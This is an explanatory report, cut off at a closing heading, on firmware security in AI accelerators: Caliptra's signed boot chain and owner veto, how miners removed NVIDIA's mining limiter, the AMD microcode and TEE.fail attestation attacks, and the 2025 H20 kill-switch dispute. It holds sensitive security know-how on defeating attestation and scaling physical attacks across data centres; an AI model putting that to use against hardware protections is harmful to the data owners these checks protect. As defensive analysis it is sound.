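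Cloud companies buy chips from many suppliers, and security varied with each supplier's design. Caliptra's founders wanted the same root of trust in every chip, so CHIPS Alliance intends for chipmakers to use its reference code unmodified. CHIPS Alliance (2024) released Caliptra 1.0 in March 2024. Version 2.0 followed in July 2025 and version 2.1 that October.

### What the block contains

Caliptra runs on a RISC-V core called VeeR (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). The core has its own boot ROM, memory and cryptographic circuits. It also has a key vault, which lets firmware use a key without being able to read it.

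Caliptra's replaceable firmware consists of the first mutable code (FMC) and the runtime firmware. The boot ROM starts the FMC, which starts the runtime, and the runtime handles requests from the rest of the chip. Caliptra can replace the runtime without restarting the machine, but replacing the FMC requires a full restart.

Each chip's fuses hold a different 512-bit secret in scrambled form. At each cold start (a start from power-off), the hardware unscrambles the secret, derives the chip's identity from it and erases the unscrambled copy. As on the H100, further keys depend on the firmware the chip is running. The key for the FMC also depends on whether debugging is unlocked and on whose keys signed the firmware.

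### One boot, step by step

In subsystem mode, introduced in version 2.0, Caliptra controls which firmware may run on the rest of the chip. In the older passive mode, the chip's own ROM loads that firmware, and Caliptra records the hashes for attestation.

In an accelerator that uses Caliptra 2.1 in subsystem mode, two boot ROMs are among the first code to run at power-on. One is Caliptra's, and the other belongs to the manufacturer control unit (MCU), a separate microcontroller for the chipmaker's own start-up firmware. The MCU's ROM switches on the fuse controller and releases Caliptra from reset. Caliptra's hardware reads the secret fuses directly, and the MCU's ROM copies other values to Caliptra. In CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, these values include the hash of the manufacturer's keys and the minimum firmware versions.

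Caliptra's ROM next tests its cryptographic circuits on problems with known answers, and the boot fails if an answer is wrong. It then waits for firmware. The server's BMC, or a similar controller on the board, sends this in pieces of up to 256 bytes, and the ROM collects them in its own memory before checking the whole:

1. The hash of the manufacturer's key list must match the one in the fuses, and the keys in use must be on that list and unrevoked.
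2. If the fuses hold a hash of the owner's keys, the owner keys in the file must match it.
3. The manufacturer's and the owner's signatures must both verify.
4. The hashes of the FMC and the runtime must match those in the signed table of contents.
5. The security version number must not be lower than the minimum in the fuses.

If the firmware passes, the FMC and the runtime start in turn. The runtime receives a manifest, a signed list that includes the hashes of the chip's other firmware. It then places the MCU's firmware in memory that the MCU can't yet reach, hashes it and compares the hash with the one in the manifest. If they match, Caliptra sets a "go" bit and the MCU starts. The MCU fetches the remaining images, and Caliptra approves each one in much the same way.

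Caliptra can withhold a go bit but can't force the rest of the chip to wait for it. CHIPS Alliance requires that no image run before Caliptra has approved it, but the manufacturer is responsible for the circuits that enforce this outside the Caliptra subsystem. The boot also depends on the BMC, because Caliptra's ROM keeps waiting if the BMC sends nothing. Whoever controls the BMC can therefore keep the accelerator from starting, even without any key.

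### What an owner can refuse

Caliptra's firmware needs a signature from the manufacturer, which the specification calls the vendor, and one from the owner. The owner is normally the company that bought the chip, often a cloud provider. Someone who steals the chip or buys it second-hand may not have the owner's private key.

The manufacturer burns a hash of its key list into the chip's fuses during production. The hash of the owner's keys goes in separate, optional fuses that can be set after the sale. If these are empty, the ROM still checks an owner signature but accepts whichever owner key comes with the firmware, so the check doesn't limit who can sign as the owner. The ROM keeps that key until the chip loses power and requires it for any update in the meantime.

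Once the owner's hash is in place, neither the manufacturer nor the owner can install new Caliptra firmware alone. If the manufacturer's government orders it to sign a release that limits what the chip can do, the owner can decline to sign that release and keep supplying the previous one, which has both signatures. The previous release keeps working unless someone raises the minimum version in the fuses.

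The owner's veto has limits:

- The owner can't write or repair Caliptra's firmware alone, because any change needs a new signature from the manufacturer.
- The owner can't remove a restriction from a release that both parties have already signed.
- The owner has no say over the boot ROM or the circuits, which the manufacturer fixed before the sale.

The veto probably extends beyond Caliptra's own firmware. According to CHIPS Alliance's runtime documentation, the approval of other images depends on the manufacturer's and owner's signing keys, so an owner could also refuse a new manifest. That would work only on a chip whose circuits respond to the go bits.

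The veto also relies on the manufacturer's code, because Caliptra gets the hash of the owner's keys from the surrounding chip's ROM. If that ROM failed to pass on the hash, Caliptra would treat the chip as having no fixed owner. The owner could detect this through attestation, since Caliptra reports the hash of the owner's keys and whether it came from the fuses.

Someone could also disable a chip by burning a value into the owner fuses that matched nobody's keys, since the ROM would reject all firmware from then on. To prevent denial-of-service attacks, CHIPS Alliance requires chipmakers to control who can burn fuses after the sale, but it lets them design that control.

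OpenTitan, the open-source security chip, gives owners more freedom. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* distinguishes the "Silicon Creator", a fixed party that helped make the chip, from the "Silicon Owner", which can change. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* gives the owner alone the role of signing the bootloader and kernel, so the owner can run its own software at those stages. A new owner's keys still need an endorsement from the creator or the current owner, either of which could presumably refuse.

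### Version numbers and a record of updates

Caliptra's firmware has an ordinary release number and a separate security version number, and the ROM compares only the security version with the minimum stored in the fuses. The manufacturer should raise the security version only when a release fixes a serious flaw. If releases 10, 11 and 12 all have security version 3, an owner who has trouble with release 12 can go back to release 10. If release 13 has security version 4 and the minimum in the fuses rises to 4, the chip will reject all three earlier releases, even if their signatures are valid. CHIPS Alliance calls this combination critical for the largest cloud companies, which need to undo a faulty update without reopening a security hole.

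The fuses must have room for at least 64 increases in the minimum security version. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists the 2.1 firmware with security version 0, the lowest possible. Unless a manufacturer assigns its own numbers, the check will accept any signed 2.1 release.

Caliptra has a fuse that turns off its rollback check, for manufacturers that prefer to handle rollback in a separate chip on the board. They can set the fuse in the factory or later. Caliptra includes the setting in the attestation, so a customer can tell if the check is off.

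Attestation can also reveal which firmware ran earlier. Suppose version B of the runtime has a flaw, and a chip moves from version A to B and then to C without restarting. A report of the current version would show only C, although B might have let an attacker tamper with data that C still uses. Caliptra therefore keeps a running hash *R*. Each time it loads a runtime image with measurement *m*, it computes

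*R*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>old</sub> followed by *m*)

The update sequence A, B, C gives a different value of *R* from A, C. The chip's software supplies a log of the updates, and the verifier recalculates *R* from the log and compares it with the signed value. An attacker who controlled version B could falsify the log but couldn't set *R* back to match it, and only a restart from power-off clears *R*.

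### Post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key in today's common signature methods, including ECDSA, which Caliptra uses, and RSA, which NVIDIA uses for the GSP-FMC. Accelerators may stay in use for years, and nobody can add a new signature method to a boot ROM after manufacture.

In version 2, the manufacturer and the owner therefore each sign the firmware twice, once with ECDSA and once with a method designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker would have to break both. A fuse setting selects one of two methods for the second signature:

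| Method | Signature size in bytes | Available since | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS | 1,620 | Version 1.0 | Each key can sign only a fixed number of times |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | Version 2.0 | Larger keys and signatures |

An ECDSA signature takes only 96 bytes. LMS builds each key from a tree of one-time keys, and Caliptra's trees have 15 levels, so one key can make 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, signatures. The manufacturer can have 32 of these keys, which allows about a million signatures, far more than a chip's firmware releases are likely to need.

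The fuses can revoke individual keys of either type, and the manufacturer then signs with another key from its list. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the LMS keys in several secure devices in different places.

### Encrypted firmware in an open design

Caliptra has supported encrypted firmware since version 2.1, but only in subsystem mode. The feature is mainly for the MCU's firmware, which belongs to the chipmaker. Encrypting Caliptra's own firmware would achieve little, because the reference source is already public.

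For an encrypted image, the boot changes after the runtime starts. The runtime loads the MCU's firmware but doesn't activate it. The MCU's ROM sends Caliptra a decryption key and a command to decrypt the image in place. Caliptra checks the hash of the encrypted image, then decrypts it with AES-GCM, which, unlike plain counter mode, also detects changes. The MCU's ROM then commands Caliptra to activate the firmware and triggers a restart, after which the MCU runs the decrypted code.

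These steps don't specify where the MCU's ROM gets the key, or whether all chips in a product line share it.

Encryption also weakens the owner's veto, because the owner can't read an encrypted image before deciding whether to refuse it. A manufacturer could hide a restriction in the MCU's firmware, and Caliptra would correctly load that firmware from a manifest the owner had approved. The command can decrypt other images too, so the rest of a chip's firmware could be secret even if its root of trust were entirely open.

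### Accelerators that might contain Caliptra

CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra is meant for chips including data-centre GPUs and accelerators, but documents from AMD and NVIDIA don't confirm that any of their accelerators contains it.

AMD's Instinct MI455X could plausibly contain Caliptra, because AMD helped found the project and launched the chip on 23 July 2026, a year after version 2.0. In a white paper on the chip's architecture, AMD describes a "silicon root of trust" that supports SPDM, a standard for the messages devices use to prove their identity and report their firmware. In its launch statement, AMD (2026) also mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs. Caliptra can sign SPDM messages, but so can other designs, and AMD doesn't name Caliptra in either document. AMD may have used Caliptra without mentioning it, or kept its own design.

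SPDM only carries messages, so it can help another device detect untrusted firmware but can't stop the GPU from running it, although the white paper credits SPDM support with doing so. Secure boot has to block the firmware, and AMD's launch statement doesn't explain how secure boot works on the GPU.

NVIDIA also helped found Caliptra, but Hopper and Blackwell start from its own FSP. Hopper came out two years before Caliptra 1.0.

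Axiado, which makes security chips for servers, says it has integrated Caliptra. It demonstrated its version with cloud servers that use AMD's EPYC CPUs. Axiado's chip protects the server and is not an AI accelerator.

Google helped found Caliptra, but that doesn't establish which security chip its own accelerators, the TPUs, use. None of Caliptra's credited contributors are from Huawei, which makes the Ascend accelerators, though Huawei could use the design under its open licence.

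| Question | Caliptra 2.1 | OpenTitan | AMD Instinct MI455X | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the firmware? | The manufacturer and the owner | The creator for the first stage, the owner for the bootloader and kernel | Unconfirmed | NVIDIA |
| Which firmware can be encrypted? | The MCU's, and other images the chipmaker chooses | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Some, but NVIDIA doesn't identify it |
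| What is public? | The circuit design and the source code of the ROM and firmware | Source code and documentation | An outline of the security features | Driver source code, message formats and reference hashes |
| Who can change the firmware? | The manufacturer and the owner together, once the owner's hash is in the fuses | The owner, for its own stages | Unconfirmed | NVIDIA writes it, and the server's operator or the driver's user installs it |

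"Unconfirmed" doesn't mean secret. AMD, for example, may answer these questions in technical manuals or in documents it gives to customers.

### Whether published source settles the question of trust

Publishing the source lets outsiders such as MacDonald and colleagues look for flaws. It also lets rival companies work on the same code, so a hidden function would have to go unnoticed by engineers at all of them.

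A customer can also check whether the Caliptra firmware on a chip matches its source code, which is impossible with the H100's firmware. Each image includes an identifier for the version of the source it came from. The customer can look up that source, build the firmware and compare its hash with the one the chip reports. This works only if the build gives identical results on different computers and the manufacturer has added nothing of its own to the firmware.

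The hardware is much harder to check. A chip's attestation can show that the manufacturer certified the chip and which firmware the chip measured, but the boot ROM and circuits produce that report. If the manufacturer had altered them, the chip could still report the expected hashes. CHIPS Alliance lets a chipmaker use the Caliptra subsystem trademark only if it leaves the main hardware blocks unchanged. This gives the chipmaker a legal and commercial reason to comply, but a buyer can't test compliance by running software on the chip.

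In principle, a laboratory could open a chip and compare its circuits with the published design. The examination would probably destroy the chip and reveal little about others in the same shipment. The laboratory would also need more than the published source, because CHIPS Alliance's specification omits the physical layout, the analogue circuits and the factory's own components.

The source code also can't prevent someone from copying a chip's secret during manufacturing. The secret in the fuses can come from Caliptra's own random number generator, equipment outside the chip, or a mixture of the two. If it comes from outside, the manufacturer or an intruder in the factory could keep a copy. Anyone who also had the key that unscrambles it could impersonate the chip and sign false attestations. CHIPS Alliance recognises this danger and lets the owner burn up to two more random values into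 the fuses after delivery. The chip then derives a new identity that someone with only the factory secret can't reproduce. The owner still has to make sure it is registering the real chip, because a thief with the stolen secret could try to register a false one at that point.

Even the published documents need checking against the code. The current specification has a note that its fuse table needs updating for version 2.0. It also still treats MCU firmware decryption as an open question, although the runtime documentation describes a working command for it.

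CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to take up less than one square millimetre of a large chip. The manufacturer's own circuits fill the rest of an accelerator, and the manufacturer can keep their design closed. One of those circuits could cut power to the arithmetic units on a secret signal without a go bit from Caliptra, and nobody would find it by reading Caliptra's source code.

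## What outsiders have managed to change

Most evidence of how well chips refuse altered firmware comes from people who have tried to get around that protection. The longest public contest over a limit on GPU use began in 2021, when NVIDIA tried to make some of its graphics cards less useful for mining cryptocurrency. The people who wanted to remove the limit owned the cards, had a financial motive and could take as long as they liked.

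### The limit on Ethereum mining

Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by having a computer calculate hashes in search of a rare result. Miners measure their speed, or hash rate, in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). GPUs did this well, and in early 2021 miners bought so many graphics cards that shops ran out. Smith and Cutress (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that one GeForce RTX 3090 had recently been able to earn about $15 a day.

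On 18 February 2021, NVIDIA announced that the driver for its upcoming RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50%. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) presented the limit as a way to get cards to gamers. NVIDIA also introduced separate mining cards with no display outputs. It had a commercial reason to separate the two markets, because a flood of used mining cards had hurt its sales after an earlier boom.

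The limit depended on recognising Ethereum mining, which reads memory almost entirely at random and runs only as fast as the memory allows. According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, this made mining easy to distinguish from games and even from other calculations.

Smith and Cutress doubted that a limit in the driver would last, since miners would need to alter only one driver to remove it from every RTX 3060. NVIDIA's Bryan Del Rizzo, the head of public relations for GeForce, soon said that "a secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the video BIOS prevented anyone from removing the limit (TechPowerUp, 2021).

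Within a month, NVIDIA had partly removed the mining limit by accident. Driver 470.05, which it gave to developers and Windows testers in March 2021, lacked some of the code for the limit. Two hardware news sites found that the RTX 3060 could mine at full speed with it. NVIDIA confirmed the mistake and withdrew the driver, but as Smith (2021) pointed out on 16 March in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, copies were already circulating and the driver had no expiry date. The mistake did less damage than it might have because the driver ran only on Windows, while most industrial miners preferred Linux, and because it still checked for some signs of a mining machine, such as a narrow connection between the card and the host.

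NVIDIA repaired the limit only in cards it had not yet shipped. From mid-May 2021, new RTX 3060s required driver 466.27 or later. Despite its lower number, 466.27, released on 29 April, was newer than 470.05. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) makes an educated guess that NVIDIA had probably blown fuses so that the new chips would reject an older video BIOS, and the newer video BIOS would reject the older drivers.

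On 18 May, NVIDIA extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, promised that cards people had already bought would keep their full speed. NVIDIA could hardly have slowed those cards, because their owners could have kept an old driver.

Miners recovered the lost speed in stages. One program restored up to 70% of a card's mining performance, and another used the idle capacity to mine a second currency at the same time. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reports that on 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could remove the limit entirely on some cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes an independent test in which an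 RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110.

The RTX 3050 and the 12 GB version of the RTX 3080 had a newer form of the limit and remained slow at mining at first. According to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022), NiceHash announced software on 19 May that restored 90% of their mining performance.

Ethereum ended GPU mining on 15 September 2022. NVIDIA removed the limit the following month, in a Windows driver that TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce 522.25 WHQL Drivers Released with RTX 4090 and DLSS3 Support* (2022) dates to 12 October. The release notes didn't mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), so the evidence comes from users and a magazine's test. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that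 an RTX 3080 Ti mined Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, at 75 MH/s with an older driver and more than 103 MH/s with the new one.

In both published tests, the limited card ran at about 70% of its unlocked speed, well above the 50% NVIDIA had announced. The mining programs may already have contained partial workarounds.

### Which layer failed

The failure in March 2021 was in NVIDIA's own release process. NVIDIA had signed driver 470.05, so the signature checks worked as designed and accepted it. The first RTX 3060s also had no effective protection against rolling back to that driver. NVIDIA could build a higher minimum version into new cards, but owners of earlier cards had no reason to install an update that would block their full-speed driver.

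It is harder to say what failed in 2022 because NiceHash didn't reveal how its software worked, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. The circumstances suggest the software defeated the limit in the driver. It was an ordinary program that card owners could download, and Tom's Hardware thought NVIDIA might respond with a new driver. Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, adds that the built-in unlocking tool for another currency, Ergo, needed administrator rights on the host. None of these reports describes anyone installing altered firmware.

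The best evidence about the mining limit's design is its removal in October 2022, when a new driver lifted it from cards whose silicon had not changed and whose owners had apparently not updated the video BIOS. The chip and firmware may have helped ensure that only an approved driver could run, as Del Rizzo claimed, but they evidently didn't limit mining on their own. The driver runs on the host, which the card's owner controls, so the limit was where the owner could most easily interfere with it.

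There is no public evidence that the firmware signature check failed at any stage. The check didn't protect the key decision of whether a program counted as mining.

The limit was still useful to NVIDIA, which was trying to get through a shortage. On the cards sold from mid-May 2021, a working full unlock took almost a year to appear, and by then mining paid much less. Smith put the profit from an RTX 3060 without the limit at around $5 a day in March 2021, while Tom's Hardware put it at about $3.50 for the much faster RTX 3080 Ti when NiceHash released its unlock. The delay would have been much less useful if NVIDIA had needed the limit to last for the life of the card.

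### Other attacks, by the access they needed

The mining limit had to withstand only the card's owner, working on their own computer. Other attacks on chips and their makers have started with a break-in to a company's network, administrator rights on a server, or physical access to the hardware.

**Access to the manufacturer's network.** On 23 February 2022, NVIDIA discovered that intruders had broken into its systems. They had taken employee credentials and proprietary information and begun to leak it, according to a company statement quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. NVIDIA's network security had failed, and the company responded by strengthening it, bringing in outside experts and notifying the police, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach proprietary data leaked online* (2022).

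The leaked files also included certificates for signing Windows software. Windows uses such certificates to decide whether to load a driver, but a GPU checks its firmware against a different key. Theft of firmware signing keys would have been far more serious, but NVIDIA's statement doesn't mention any.

**Administrator rights on the host.** The clearest recent failure of a signature check was in AMD's CPUs. AMD can issue signed updates to correct a CPU's microcode, the low-level code that controls how it carries out some instructions. Researchers at Google found that someone with administrator rights outside any virtual machine could make a CPU accept microcode that AMD had not written. Google attributes this to an insecure hash function in the signature check, according to an advisory quoted by Security Affairs. A signature covers only the hash of an image, so a weak hash function can undermine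 it even if the private key remains secret.

Google reported the AMD microcode flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD had a fix by 17 December, and the companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025). Google demonstrated the attack on four generations of AMD's Zen processors, and Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists a fifth as affected. A complete repair requires a new server BIOS, because an operating system update isn't enough.

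The flaw is in CPUs, but it matters to people who rent accelerators because a customer's data passes through a confidential virtual machine on its way to a GPU in confidential mode. An attacker could use the flaw to break the protection around that virtual machine. The provider's administrators are the most likely to have the access this attack requires, and confidential mode is meant to keep them out.

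CVE-2021-23201, the flaw in one of NVIDIA's internal microcontrollers, belongs in the same group because exploiting it required similar access and also undermined the check on where firmware came from.

TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, defeats attestation on servers with current Intel and AMD processors. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a protected area for running programs.) An attacker who has physical access to the server's memory and controls its operating system can overcome the CPU's memory encryption and extract the secret keys that the CPU uses to sign its attestation reports.

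Intel's notice *TEE.fail*, dated 28 October 2025, lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Two earlier attacks worked only on systems with an older type of memory.

The attack extends to NVIDIA's GPUs because a GPU in confidential mode relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation." With keys taken from the CPU, they could run a GPU workload outside the protected environment and still pass NVIDIA's attestation check. The failure was not in the GPU's firmware or its signature check.

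Neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix, according to SC Media. Chipmakers often say their products aren't meant to resist attacks that require physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these protections are supposed to withstand such attacks. Georgia Tech's page *TEE.fail* describes the purpose of these products in a similar way. Their makers offer them to customers who put data on servers they don't control. For an AI developer who wants to keep model weights from a data centre's owner, Schneier's objection is more relevant than the chipmakers' position, because the owner can open any server in the building.

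Someone with physical access to the chip can induce a fault that defeats the signature check itself, so that unsigned firmware runs even though the signature method and the private key are sound. Sensors and repeated checks make this harder, but fixing a weakness in the circuits themselves requires a new version of the chip. Zabrocki and Matrosov reported an ambiguity in the RISC-V specification, but their finding doesn't show that anyone has run altered firmware on an H100 by inducing a fault.

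### What counts as changing a chip

Each of these attacks gives the attacker a different capability, though news reports often call them all "hacking" or "unlocking" a chip.

| What the outsider changes | Example | Did a firmware signature check fail? | What the outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firmware | AMD's microcode flaw | Yes | Control over code inside the processor |
| The memory or the board | Fitting larger memory chips to a graphics card | No | Different hardware around the same GPU |
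| A limit in the driver | Removing the mining limit | Apparently not | Full speed for a kind of work the manufacturer wanted to slow |
| What a remote verifier believes | TEE.fail | No | Trust from a customer who would otherwise refuse to send data |

A skilled repairer can replace a GPU's memory chips or move the GPU to a new board. This does not bypass the firmware check, because the boot ROM and fuses stay with the GPU, which still uses the same key. The new memory may need different timing, which on Ampere comes from a script in the video BIOS, so the repairer has to find an image that suits the new parts and that the GPU will still accept.

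Removing the external root of trust from a board that has one would likewise leave the boot ROM's own check in place.

These differences affect what a manufacturer can do in response. If someone has defeated a limit in the driver, the manufacturer can write a better driver but can't make the holder install it. If someone has used a stolen key to deceive a verifier, the manufacturer can revoke the key once it learns which one was stolen, and the verifier will stop trusting that key without any change to the chip. If altered firmware is running on the chip, the manufacturer may not be able to trust anything the chip reports, including which firmware it has loaded.

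### Why a flaw in a boot ROM lasts

A manufacturer can fix a flaw in ordinary firmware by signing a new version. This is usually enough for customers who are worried about intruders, because they want the fix and will install it. But someone who has the chip and wants to exploit the flaw will refuse the update. The manufacturer can then close the flaw only if the chip's rollback protection already blocks the old firmware.

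Updates cannot change a boot ROM, so a flaw in one remains even on the chips of people who want it fixed. If the ROM accepted a forged signature, correcting the next firmware in the chain would not help, because an attacker could give the ROM different firmware to load. The manufacturer could correct the ROM only in chips it had not yet made, much as NVIDIA could enforce a new minimum driver only on RTX 3060s it had not yet shipped.

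AMD's microcode flaw falls between these cases. According to SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections*, the faulty signature check is in the part of the CPU's read-only memory that loads microcode. AMD could still issue a fix, probably because the server's BIOS can load corrected microcode before an attacker can load anything else. The flaw presumably remains in the read-only memory. If so, the protection depends on the corrected BIOS running at every start, and an owner who could reinstall an older BIOS might be able to make the flaw exploitable again.

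A permanent flaw can be hard to exploit. An attacker might have to open the chip to reach an error in the boot ROM, while anyone with an account on the server might be able to exploit a flaw in replaceable firmware. The firmware flaw could then do much more damage before it is repaired.

### From one chip to ten thousand

An attack that works once in a laboratory may be of little use to someone with a data centre full of accelerators. How widely it can be used depends mainly on whether it defeats something all the chips share.

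Software changes spread most easily. The driver NVIDIA released by accident worked on every RTX 3060 whose video BIOS accepted it, and each owner needed only a copy. NiceHash had to work out how to remove each version of the limit once, and its program then did so automatically. An attack using AMD's microcode flaw also works on every unpatched CPU of an affected generation. It requires administrator rights, which someone who administers ten thousand such servers already has on all of them. An outside intruder would first have to gain those rights on each network.

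A stolen key compromises only the chips that share it. A decryption key common to one model would expose the firmware of every GPU of that model, but someone who extracted an H100's identity key could impersonate only that GPU. Even so, one stolen identity key could do wider harm than one altered chip. A dishonest provider might use it to answer verifiers on behalf of many machines, until someone noticed the same identity on too many machines and the manufacturer revoked it.

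Attacks that need physical access can be quick, though they seem the hardest to repeat because the attacker has to handle each machine. An account of TEE.fail that Schneier quotes describes it as a "three-minute attack". With eight GPUs in each server, ten thousand GPUs would fill 1,250 servers, and spending three minutes on each would take 62.5 hours. That excludes the time needed to shut the servers down, open them and gain control of their operating systems, but a provider that owned the building could do all of this during ordinary maintenance.

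Induced faults are less predictable because they depend on tiny differences in voltage and timing between chips. An attacker may have to adjust the equipment for each chip, try many times and accept that some chips will break. If the altered firmware doesn't survive a restart, the attacker also has to repeat the work whenever the chip loses power. A researcher who wants to read one secret from one chip can tolerate this, but the operator of a large training cluster would need every altered chip to start reliably.

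## The 2025 dispute over a kill switch in the H20

In July 2025, China's internet regulator raised the possibility that NVIDIA's H20 contained a secret kill switch that could turn off chips Chinese companies had already bought. The H20 is a less capable GPU from the Hopper generation. NVIDIA developed it for China after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2023, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

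### The summons and the denial

The US government had banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July. NVIDIA had reportedly just ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, its manufacturer. In May, US senator Tom Cotton had proposed that export-controlled AI chips have a way to verify their location.

On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned NVIDIA to explain the "backdoor" risks of the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal checks. The CAC cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information and asked for "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

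Reports differ on what the CAC alleged. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates its statement as saying that US experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies "are already mature". That could mean only that NVIDIA knows how to build them. In TRT World's (2025) version, the chips themselves have these technologies, and Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) took the CAC to mean that they were built into the H20. The CAC didn't name the experts. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, written soon after the summons, found no public evidence for the accusation.

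NVIDIA immediately denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them", as Fortune (2025) reported. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and warned that hackers could exploit one.

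Reber also argued against US proposals to require such controls, and CPO Magazine thought he was addressing US lawmakers at least as much as the CAC. He recommended "independent validation" of security but cited none for the H20. Neither side had given the public anything technical to examine.

### Sales to China after the summons

China responded coolly to the renewed H20 sales. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes the Chinese government as wary of US control over its supply of powerful GPUs. Attention then moved to the H200, another Hopper GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026) describes the H200 as around six times as powerful as the H20.

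In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department set conditions in January 2026, including a requirement that a third party test the chips' performance and security in the United States (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). The US government also collected a 25% tariff when the chips entered the country. H200s made in Taiwan therefore passed through US territory on their way to China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May that this route had made Beijing worry about hidden vulnerabilities.

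Beijing's position on purchases seemed to change repeatedly. In January, officials reportedly told some companies that they would approve H200s only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In March, Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing had given full approval. By May, ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy, but NVIDIA had delivered nothing, and the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

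From December 2025 to May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). In August, Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 H200s. According to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026), the companies could use them only in Hong Kong. By November, about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

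On 17 November 2026, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The day before, the Trump administration had moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that planned to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

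It is hard to tell how much the fear of a kill switch contributed to this. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes Beijing's import restrictions to a wish to depend less on American technology. A government with that aim has a reason to publicise doubts about a foreign chip even without evidence, but the aim could itself come from a real fear of kill switches.

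### Three claims that need different evidence

The dispute involves three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **A switch exists now.** H20s already contain a mechanism by which someone other than the holder can stop them.
- **NVIDIA could sign disabling firmware.** The company has the key and the knowledge to make firmware that stops an H20 from working.
- **NVIDIA could deliver that firmware without the holder's consent.** The company could get it running on a chip whose holder hasn't agreed to it.

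Reber denied that a switch exists, and there is no public evidence that he was wrong. In the November 2026 column *'Kill switch'*, Sharma (2026) noted that there was no widely documented case of NVIDIA, AMD or Intel admitting that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation. Sharma also wrote that chipmakers can shut down chips through tracking systems, but later explained that tracking data alone can't stop a chip and that a manufacturer has to build a switch deliberately.

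The CAC's claim about tracking has more support. In ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (2026), the US congressman Bill Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately admitted that the company could build location tracking into its chips. This is a second-hand account of what NVIDIA could do, and it doesn't show that the H20 has tracking. According to the article, the location check under discussion in Congress would reveal smuggling only afterwards and couldn't disconnect a chip.

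Reber's denial leaves open whether NVIDIA could sign or deliver firmware that disables the chip. He objected to "hardwiring" a kill switch into a chip and approved of optional software that the user controls. Such firmware fits neither description, because NVIDIA could add it after the sale and the user couldn't change it.

### From signing firmware to disabling a chip

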